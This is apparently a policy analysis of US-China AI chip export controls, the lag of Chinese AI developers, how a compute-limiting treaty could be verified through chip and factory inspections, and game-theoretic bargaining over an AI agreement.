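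- In September DeepSeek released software for calculation and communication on the Ascend 950. Its published communication speeds come from an experimental system that engineers tuned by hand, as Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) points out.
- By December DeepSeek was serving large numbers of V4.1-Flash users on the Ascend 950.

The work claimed in June falls far short of training a leading model from scratch, which Epoch AI says takes tens of thousands of chips. The team was refining a finished model on a thousand 910Cs, which have about the computing power of 770 H100s.

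DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei chips. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) attributes the plan to industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware. Huawei will probably make about 320,000 of the 950DT version in 2026, enough for a large training run if DeepSeek gets priority over other customers.

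### Delays in late 2026

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new US rule on foreign data centres could push the release into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5.

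Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times, and one person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. If each new Kimi model is six months behind at release, then just before its replacement arrives it is 12 months behind on a six-month schedule and 18 months behind on a 12-month schedule. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro make the real lag shorter.

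Large companies are affected too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have other income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while the start-ups need new models to attract investors.

Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, said earlier in 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. But in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

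### Have the controls failed, or is their effect delayed?

People who think the controls have failed point out that Chinese models are still only months behind, four years after the first broad chip rules. They argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient and given Huawei customers. They expect developers to get round the newest rule by renting computing power through middlemen in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, using the H200s stored in Hong Kong, or moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, so they think the lag should stay at roughly four to eight months through 2027 and 2028.

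Alternatively, the controls may have hardly been tested, because Chinese developers could still use so many Nvidia chips. The earlier formula can be used to estimate roughly how losing those chips might affect them. The table assumes that developers start with a tenth of the hardware, that distillation narrows the gap to threefold, and that rented chips provide 37% of China's computing power, as ChinaTalk estimates.

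| What Chinese developers have | Gap in effective computing power | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and rented chips | 3× | 5 months |
| Distillation only | 4.8× | 7–8 months |
| Rented chips only | 10× | 11 months |
| Neither | 16× | 13 months |

Each further doubling of the hardware gap adds a little over three months to the lag. If so, Chinese releases should slip in 2027 and the lag should pass a year by 2028, with start-ups affected first. By the same arithmetic, past controls appear to have had an effect, since even just doubling the hardware gap would have delayed Chinese developers by about three months.

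A delayed effect fits the evidence from late 2026 better, since Moonshot apparently cannot replace its foreign computing power with chips in China. But a wider gap in 2027 would not prove that export controls caused it, because American companies are also blocking distillation. GLM-5.5 was already late when the data centre rule took effect. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also describe a cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones catch up by copying and distilling, so a gap measured soon after an American release can look worse than it is.

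By 2028, Chinese developers' computing power will depend heavily on domestic chip production. UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors that year, up from 40% in 2025. But that share could rise simply because China imports fewer chips, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power developers will have.

DeepSeek's V5 should be a more useful test. If DeepSeek trains it on Ascend chips from the start, releases it in 2027 and comes within about six months of the best American models on tests it could not prepare for, the case that the controls have failed will be much stronger. If DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia chips again, or uses Ascend only for a smaller model, Chinese developers will still depend on chips that the United States can cut off.

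## Could control of chipmaking make a US-China AI agreement verifiable?

Control of chipmaking could let the United States and China track most of each other's new AI chips, but only if China opened its factories to inspectors. Watching ASML's EUV machines would not be enough, because Chinese factories make AI chips without them. Inspectors would also have to find the chips each country already owns, and a strict agreement could fail if even a small share stayed hidden.

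### Why count chips?

Inspectors can only enforce a limit on something they can measure. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, and software is easy to copy in secret. Most proposals therefore limit the number of calculations used to train a model, and track the chips that could perform them. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

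Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and more than 80% of the electricity they use goes to work other than AI. A government could also split a large training run across several small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide it.

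*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that, besides tracking new chips, inspectors must find the chips that already exist and check what all the known chips are doing.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by MIRI researchers, contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building such a system until it is safe. The researchers think that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and at first be the only members of its executive council.

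| Activity | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips outside a monitored site | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must move them to a monitored site |

These limits are low. The draft would ban a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10^24 operations.

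Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factories that make the logic dies and the HBM, through packaging and assembly, until the finished chips were in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap total production.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but the whole council would have to agree to each transfer of equipment for making AI chips. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. They especially want to prevent a country from joining, building up a supply chain and then leaving.

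The equipment rule covers transfers both within and between countries. With only two council members, Washington could stop the Chinese company Aishengna from delivering its own immersion machine to SMIC, and Beijing could stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to Intel.

Members could freely trade equipment for making other kinds of chip. This rule would be hard to apply to immersion machines, which can print both those chips and the restricted ones. The American controls on individual factories have the same problem.

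The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. Officials would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. The restrictions could affect SMIC's next process, the Shenzhen EUV prototype and ASML's more powerful light source. A ban on all three would preserve ASML's lead.

### Is production concentrated enough?

These proposals assume that a few companies control the supply of AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that only ASML makes EUV machines, and that two or three companies dominate HBM. They mention China's own supply chain only as a caveat. Koopmanschap and Barten say that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM, which leaves out CXMT.

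The assumption holds for most of the world's AI chips, since Huawei's 2026 output is worth less than 4% of Nvidia's. But an agreement has to account for nearly every chip, including those from China's much smaller supply chain.

| Stage | Main producers outside China | Producers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | SMIC, with Huawei adding its own factories |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
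| Lithography machines | ASML | Aishengna (immersion), SMEE (dry) |

Inspectors could learn a lot about TSMC by counting EUV machines, but they would learn nothing about SMIC. Counting immersion machines is a poor substitute, because SMIC's advanced lines need only a small share of the ones China has imported.

Inspectors would do better to count HBM for now. Huawei's HBM supply limits how many HBM-based chips it can make, so inspectors at CXMT and XMC could estimate the maximum. But this count would miss the 950PR, which accounts for more than 40% of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. The 950PR uses a different kind of memory, so inspectors would have to recognise it by its logic die.

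A separate Chinese supply chain leaves inspectors with less independent evidence, though verification may still be possible because China's main chip factories are large and well known. Inspectors could compare Nvidia's sales with TSMC's wafer records and with memory shipments from South Korea. For a Huawei chip with an SMIC die and CXMT memory, nearly all the records would come from Chinese companies. ASML knows where it delivered its immersion machines, but it will have no records of Aishengna's deliveries.

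### What would China have to open?

Scher and Thiergart suggest registering every important factory, documenting each transfer of parts and chips, and using inspectors and cameras to check the records. In China, inspectors would need access to the advanced lines at SMIC and Huawei, the HBM lines at CXMT and XMC, the plants that package and test AI chips, and Aishengna's delivery records. The United States and its partners would have to open their own factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan. Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, which Scher and colleagues suggest copying.

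SMIC would have to reveal information it now keeps secret, above all its yield, because uncertainty about yield could let a factory hide chips it diverts. A wafer has space for about 177 dies of 400 mm². If SMIC got 56 good dies from each wafer but reported 53, it could divert 5% of its output while understating its yield by less than two percentage points. Published estimates of SMIC's defect rate imply a yield of 30% to 57% for a die of this size.

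Inspectors could prevent this by making the factory keep every rejected die until they can watch it being destroyed. The MIRI draft similarly counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

In future, chips might report their own location. Scher and Thiergart think secure versions are at least two years away, and each government would worry that the other had built in a way to fake the signal. They suggest putting a small, simple processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. Both governments could examine the processor's design, and it could be added to existing chips.

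### What could a 5% diversion do?

Suppose China declared 95% of Huawei's 2026 output and secretly kept the other 5%, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the hidden chips ran for a year at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform:

44,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^26 operations

That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

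Whether this would break an agreement depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in other proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10^25 operations. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set the limit at 10^27.

| Training ban | Time for the hidden chips to reach it | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year |
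|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) | 16 hours | 80 |
| 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | about a week | 800 |
| 10^27 (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 1.8 years | 80,000 |

*A Narrow Path* also limits a cluster's speed to 10^19 operations a second. If the hidden chips worked together, they would exceed that limit about fourfold but stay under the limit of 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human*.

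The diversion would take very little of SMIC's capacity. If all the hidden chips were Ascend 950s, making them would take about 3,300 wafers, or 280 a month, which is 0.6% of SMIC's estimated capacity at 7 nm and below. Six wafers would provide enough logic dies to break the MIRI limit within a year.

The hidden chips are equivalent to about 0.2% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026, so they would hardly matter in an open race. They would matter much more if an agreement limited other developers. If everyone else kept to the legal limit of 10^24 operations, a secret project could train a model with 550 times as much computation.

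A real project would probably achieve less. It would need some of its chips for experiments, and DeepSeek has already failed once to train a new model on Huawei's chips. But even at a tenth of the calculated total, it would exceed the two lower limits. The danger would come from a project that stayed hidden long enough to build a model much better than the permitted ones. Crossing the 10^24 limit alone would not be dangerous, because MIRI set it low as a precaution.

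### Could China hide the chips?

At about 1 kilowatt each, 44,000 H100-equivalents would draw 44 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the test they cite, an image classifier found every data centre above that size but missed all four of the smaller ones.

China could therefore split the chips among nine sites of about 5 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept even a 30% extra cost for training across many sites. SMIC's older process makes the chips harder to hide, because they use more electricity for the same work. If they needed twice as much, each of the nine sites would draw about 10 megawatts.

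A government could also disguise a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents whose owners are trying to conceal them. They caution that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can.

### Could China hide a factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory making frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. They expect this to remain true for the next few years.

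That is probably right for a secret factory built from scratch. Printing 280 wafers a month would take only part of one immersion machine's time, but the factory would still need a clean room, skilled engineers and working machines for hundreds of other steps. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025) think governments already have the technology to spot new factories and confirm that old ones have shut down.

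The Shenzhen EUV project is a partial test of how well China can keep such work secret. Its staff used false names, and the prototype had been finished for most of a year when Reuters reported on it. But people involved eventually talked, and it is unclear whether foreign intelligence agencies already knew.

Making undeclared chips would be easier in a known factory than in a covert one. SMIC makes phone processors and AI chips with the same equipment, and satellite images cannot show which of the two a factory is making. An inspector inside the factory could tell, because the AI dies are about three times as large. The claim about covert factories is therefore much more reassuring if China allows inspections of its known ones.

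Barnett and colleagues also consider a simpler agreement, in which every country stops making new advanced chips. Rival governments could check this from outside by watching for signs that factories had shut down, such as a fall in electricity use. But SMIC would have to stop making phone processors too. If it kept making them, inspectors would again have to go inside to check it was not also making AI chips.

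### The chips already in use

Even perfect monitoring of new chips would miss those already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which researchers could trace to a company. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would still be missing.

Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that China has received between 100,000 and 1 million smuggled H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents falls in the middle of that range and is about ten times the 5% diversion.

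The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a monitored site, but allows inspectors two years to find the smallest clusters. Its expected timetable has them finding clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those of more than 100 within 100 days. Inspectors would compare sales records with declared chips, interview technicians and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

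They could also demand to see a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto any inspection on its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion but wouldn't reveal what was inside the site.

Old chips should become a smaller problem over time as they fail or become obsolete. Monitoring production would then matter more, because a secret project would need new chips to replace them.

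### How quickly could a country break out?

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and building forbidden capacity before others can respond. At first, it would depend almost entirely on the chips already installed. If China expelled the inspectors and used all 1.8 million H100-equivalents now in the country at 40% of their rated speed, in about eight days it could do as much computation as training Grok 4 took. The United States has roughly 14 million and could do the same in about one day. Real training runs would take longer because the chips are spread over many sites.

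Chipmaking would matter more if the breakout continued for a year or longer. At 2026 rates, Nvidia would add 23 million H100-equivalents in a year and Huawei fewer than 1 million. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a bare wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, so if inspectors had confirmed that its AI production had stopped, other countries would have about that long to react before a restart produced new chips.

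A stockpile of unfinished parts, like the one Huawei built from TSMC and Samsung supplies, would shorten that warning time, so inspectors would have to count loose dies and HBM stacks as well as finished chips.

Under the MIRI draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government planning a breakout would have little reason to comply, and the draft acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme. It allows other members to respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Strikes on China or the United States would be extremely dangerous because both have nuclear weapons.

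Scher and colleagues also discuss chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A stricter agreement could require destroying existing chips and closing the factories, so that rebuilding would take a decade or more. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of permitted AI.

### What if training needs fewer chips?

Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. If that continued, a secret project could match Grok 4 with fewer and fewer chips. Starting from the 44,000 H100-equivalents in the diversion example, and still allowing a year for the training run:

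| Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Years from now | What the site might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 | A 10-megawatt site with large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | A building with air-cooled chillers, like a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 5.5 | A 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring chip production does. More efficient chips would make the sites that house them even harder to find, because the same work would use less electricity.

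This is why the MIRI draft restricts research into training methods as well as chips. Enforcing that would be harder than counting machines, because a small group testing a new method would leave little physical evidence. But the draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview and keep track of. If the restrictions only halved the rate of progress, so that each threefold improvement took two years, it would take almost seven years before a secret project needed only 1,000 chips.

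Lithography would also be less useful as a control if dangerous AI training needed only a little computing power, because a project could then use older chips, which many more factories can make. The MIRI draft already counts anything made at 28 nm or below as an advanced chip, and Chinese factories make 28 nm chips for cars and consumer electronics. If such chips became good enough for dangerous training, inspectors would have to watch much of China's ordinary chip industry.

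## Does the lithography gap make the two governments more willing to agree?

The lithography gap would make it easier for the United States and China to agree on limits to AI if both governments expected the gap to last and both thought racing was dangerous. In late 2026 neither condition seems to hold. Beijing is spending heavily to close the gap, and President Trump publicly dismisses the danger. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but mostly about warnings and safety tests.

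### The case that a lead helps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to use its lead to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. With China he has four levels of agreement in mind, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

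Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

A slowdown also shrinks the American lead less if China slows down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Cutting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more,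 but probably not eliminate it. Halving that computing power would set them back a little over three months, according to the earlier formula for effective computing power.

The last premise is that China, if it expects to lose the race, should welcome a limit that also binds the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think Washington may have to push Beijing towards that conclusion by threatening to restrict trade. Parts for lithography machines would be an obvious thing to withhold.

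Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but a US lead of six or seven months is too short to provide that. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese progress depends on American progress, the US could slow down for longer, but it might not need China's agreement to do so. The lead may therefore be a better reason for the US to slow down alone than to expect a deal.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors. It has supported them for some time. Speaking for the company at a Senate hearing, Chhabra (2025) said that chips and the tools to make them are the most important thing the US can control. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (Bloomberg, 2026).

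### The case that it gets in the way

American opponents of a slowdown also argue that the US should not give up any of its lead, however large it is. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the US was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Trump says the US is ahead and he wants to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports.

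Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent excuse. The events of September fit that prediction: Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China win, even though the US had a lead of several months and far more computing power.

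Goldstein and Salib themselves think Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing's response to Amodei supports their view. Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, and the foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A senior Chinese security official also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries.

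But Chinese officials still call for cooperation. The same foreign ministry spokesman said all parties should work together on AI. In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese officials object to being asked for restraint by a country that is restricting their supply of chips.

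China would also have to let inspectors see what it most wants to hide, perhaps including the Shenzhen EUV project. Export controls make this harder for China to accept, because inspectors might learn which restricted parts the project uses and where it got them.

Governments have sometimes avoided this problem by limiting only what they can observe from a distance. The New Indian Express gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be hard to monitor from a distance, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions.

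Critics also question whether a larger lead would make anyone safer. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why Americans should assume they would still control AI that powerful. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. Lithography is a plausible example. Washington withheld EUV machines to protect its lead, Beijing set up a secret project to build its own, and Washington can now cite that project as a reason for tighter controls.

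### Bargaining while power shifts

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys some of what governments are fighting over, so there is usually a way to divide it that both would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why they may still fail to agree on one. They may disagree about who would win, and neither can take the other's word because both have a reason to bluff. Or they may expect one side to break the deal later, when it has become stronger.

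Robert Powell developed the second reason in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If power is about to shift far and fast enough, the declining side may prefer to fight now, because any deal it makes today will be reopened on worse terms. This happens when the shift is larger than what both sides would lose by fighting.

Neither of them was writing about AI, but an AI race is similar if it is also dangerous for both sides. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points and that racing destroys all of them with probability p. Washington expects to win 80 points and leave Beijing 20 if nothing goes wrong. Beijing thinks it can raise its share to 40 by waiting for its own lithography machines.

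Racing is worth 80 × (1 − p) to Washington. It will not accept less than that in a deal, so the most it will offer Beijing is:

100 − 80 × (1 − p) = 20 + 80p

Racing is worth 40 × (1 − p) to Beijing, so the least it will accept is:

40 − 40p

A deal is possible only if Washington's best offer is at least as large as Beijing's minimum:

20 + 80p ≥ 40 − 40p

p ≥ 1/6

| Chance that racing destroys everything | Washington's best offer | Beijing's minimum | Is a deal possible? |
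|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 38 | No |
| 17% (one in six) | 33 | 33 | Only just |
| 30% | 44 | 28 | Yes |

If both governments expected the gap to last, Beijing would expect only 20 points from racing and would accept 20 − 20p, so a deal would be possible at any risk p above zero. A deal would also be possible at any risk above zero if both expected a 60–40 split whenever they raced, because Washington would then offer up to 40 + 60p. In this example, a deal fails because the governments disagree about the future, so a larger gap helps only if it reduces that disagreement.

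The two governments can also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 5% and Beijing at 30%, Washington offers 24 but Beijing wants 28. If Washington saw no risk, it would offer only 20, and Beijing would accept only if it put the risk at 50% or more. Washington's estimate matters more because it has more to lose from a failed race. Trump's public dismissal of AI fears is therefore a serious obstacle, if it reflects what he believes.

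Powell's problem can appear even when the two governments agree on all the facts. Suppose both think Washington would win 80 points by racing now, but that the split will be 60–40 once China has its own machines. If Washington slows down, Beijing can later demand at least 40 − 40p, which leaves Washington at most 60 + 40p. Washington will slow down only if that is at least as good as racing now:

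60 + 40p ≥ 80 − 80p

p ≥ 1/6

The threshold is the same as before, but now the cause is that Beijing cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. A treaty could address this by restricting new chipmaking equipment as well as AI, as the MIRI draft does. But Beijing would be giving up the machines it hoped would make it an equal, and it would want something in return.

### Will the race still be open when the machines arrive?

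Waiting for its own EUV machines makes sense for Beijing only if nobody wins the AI race first. The forecasts discussed earlier put commercial production on Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s or later. Amodei fears that AI systems could do damage costing hundreds of billions of dollars within 6 to 12 months. If Beijing believed that AI would be decisive by 2030, machines arriving in 2038 would be of little use to it in negotiations now.

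Suppose it saw only a one-in-four chance that the race would still be open when its machines were ready. It would then expect 25 points instead of 40, and the risk needed for a deal would fall from 17% to about 5%:

20 + 80p ≥ 25 − 25p

p ≥ 5 / 105 ≈ 5%

Some evidence suggests that Beijing expects a longer race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, says Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips and mostly don't believe in superintelligence. That is an American blogger's interpretation, but it would explain why Beijing accepts a shortage of computing power today to give Huawei a market. Chinese commentators acknowledge the gap. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that Chinese models could trail for "quite some time"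 and that the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have a different model of a two-player race, which includes the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. The New Indian Express reports that the laggard stops catching up this way when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is reduced.

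In the bargaining example, either change can help, because having fewer chips also lowers what Beijing expects to win. But export controls lower Beijing's expectations only if it thinks they will keep working. If it thinks they are temporary, it has a reason to wait for its own machines. Evidence that AI is dangerous would affect both governments, and the United States could share it without losing its lead.

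### Controls as a concession

A deal would also need a way to transfer some of the benefits. At a risk of 20%, Beijing's minimum is 32 points, 12 more than Washington thinks Beijing would win in a race. Washington could make up the difference with lower tariffs, access to American AI models, or looser export controls. Amodei's plan rules out looser export controls, so he would have to persuade Beijing with the other two or by appealing to the danger itself.

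The United States has already relaxed some controls in trade talks, but it received no limits on AI in return. It suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the rare earths truce, and in December 2025 it agreed to allow H200 sales. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It has kept the controls on the best chips and on chipmaking equipment.

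The H200 was worth little as a concession because Beijing held back most of the imports. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complains of a "paucity of orders" and thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. High-bandwidth memory, which Chinese negotiators have already asked for, would be more useful to Huawei.

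EUV machines would be worth far more to China, but Washington would find it hard to undo the sale if Beijing broke the agreement.

| Concession | What happens if Washington withdraws it |
|---|---|
| Renting chips in foreign data centres | The provider can switch off access at once |
| Finished AI chips | Deliveries stop, but China keeps chips that stay useful for a few years |
| Servicing of lithography machines | The machines gradually become slower and less accurate |
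| Immersion DUV machines | China keeps the machines and may be able to maintain some of them |
| EUV machines | China keeps the machines and whatever its engineers have learned from them |

A calculation with immersion machines shows the difference. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate for one NXT:1980i, 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a year, is worth about 77,000 H100-equivalents. In just under eight years the machine could support as much computing power as the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong:

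600,000 / 77,000 ≈ 7.8 years

One more immersion machine would add almost nothing today, because China already has plenty. An EUV machine would add more, because SMIC could start learning to use it and Chinese toolmakers could study a complete working machine.

Servicing the ASML machines China already has looks like a better concession than selling it new ones. China needs servicing continuously, so Washington could allow it for a few months at a time and stop if inspectors lost access to the factories. The concession would lose value as Chinese engineers learned to do the work themselves.

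Beijing has its own reason to distrust such an offer, since Congress could restore any control Trump promised to relax. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which Guo Shan of Hutong Research, cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, says leaves Trump less room to deliver on his promises. The MATCH Act would take away much of Trump's discretion over equipment. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, doesn't think good relations between the leaders will change America's basic decision to compete with China.

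### Taiwan

Most of the world's advanced logic chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. One objection to the export controls is that they weaken China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. When Huawei could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that destroyed the factories would have hurt Huawei too. Now such a war would deprive American companies of most of their new AI chips, while SMIC could go on producing.

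The argument is weaker than it first appears. A war would probably also cut SMIC off from foreign parts, photoresist and repairs. And destroying TSMC would not remove the chips that American companies already have. The United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and there are about 1.8 million inside China, where chip designers add about 1.1 million a year. If American production stopped completely and no chips wore out, China would need about 11 years to catch up:

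(14 − 1.8) / 1.1 ≈ 11 years

China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories intact, because only ASML makes the EUV machines they use, and the machines need its parts and engineers to keep running. But China may also have less to lose if the factories are destroyed.

The greater danger is that Beijing might come to believe the United States was about to gain a permanent, decisive advantage. An attack that looked far too costly in an ordinary trade dispute might then look better than waiting. This possibility could give both governments another reason to agree. In the bargaining example, a 10% chance of losing control of AI is too low for a deal. If racing also carried a separate 10% chance of an equally destructive war, the total risk would be 19%, which is above the threshold:

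1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Some of this risk would remain if the US sold China finished chips but no machines, though Chinese companies would depend on TSMC again and would lose more from a war. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s suggests that it wants to avoid this dependence.

### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

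After the Washington meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump's officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. China's commerce ministry had said on 24 September that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), though the Biden administration had also held one in 2024.

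Negotiating AI and trade together makes it easier to exchange a chip concession for minerals or tariff cuts. It also means that a dispute over soybeans could delay work on AI safety.

Bessent says the dialogue will set up a direct channel for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious AI incident. He also expects the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

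These measures would help in a crisis, but they do not limit training or computing power. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he also said the technology needed watching.

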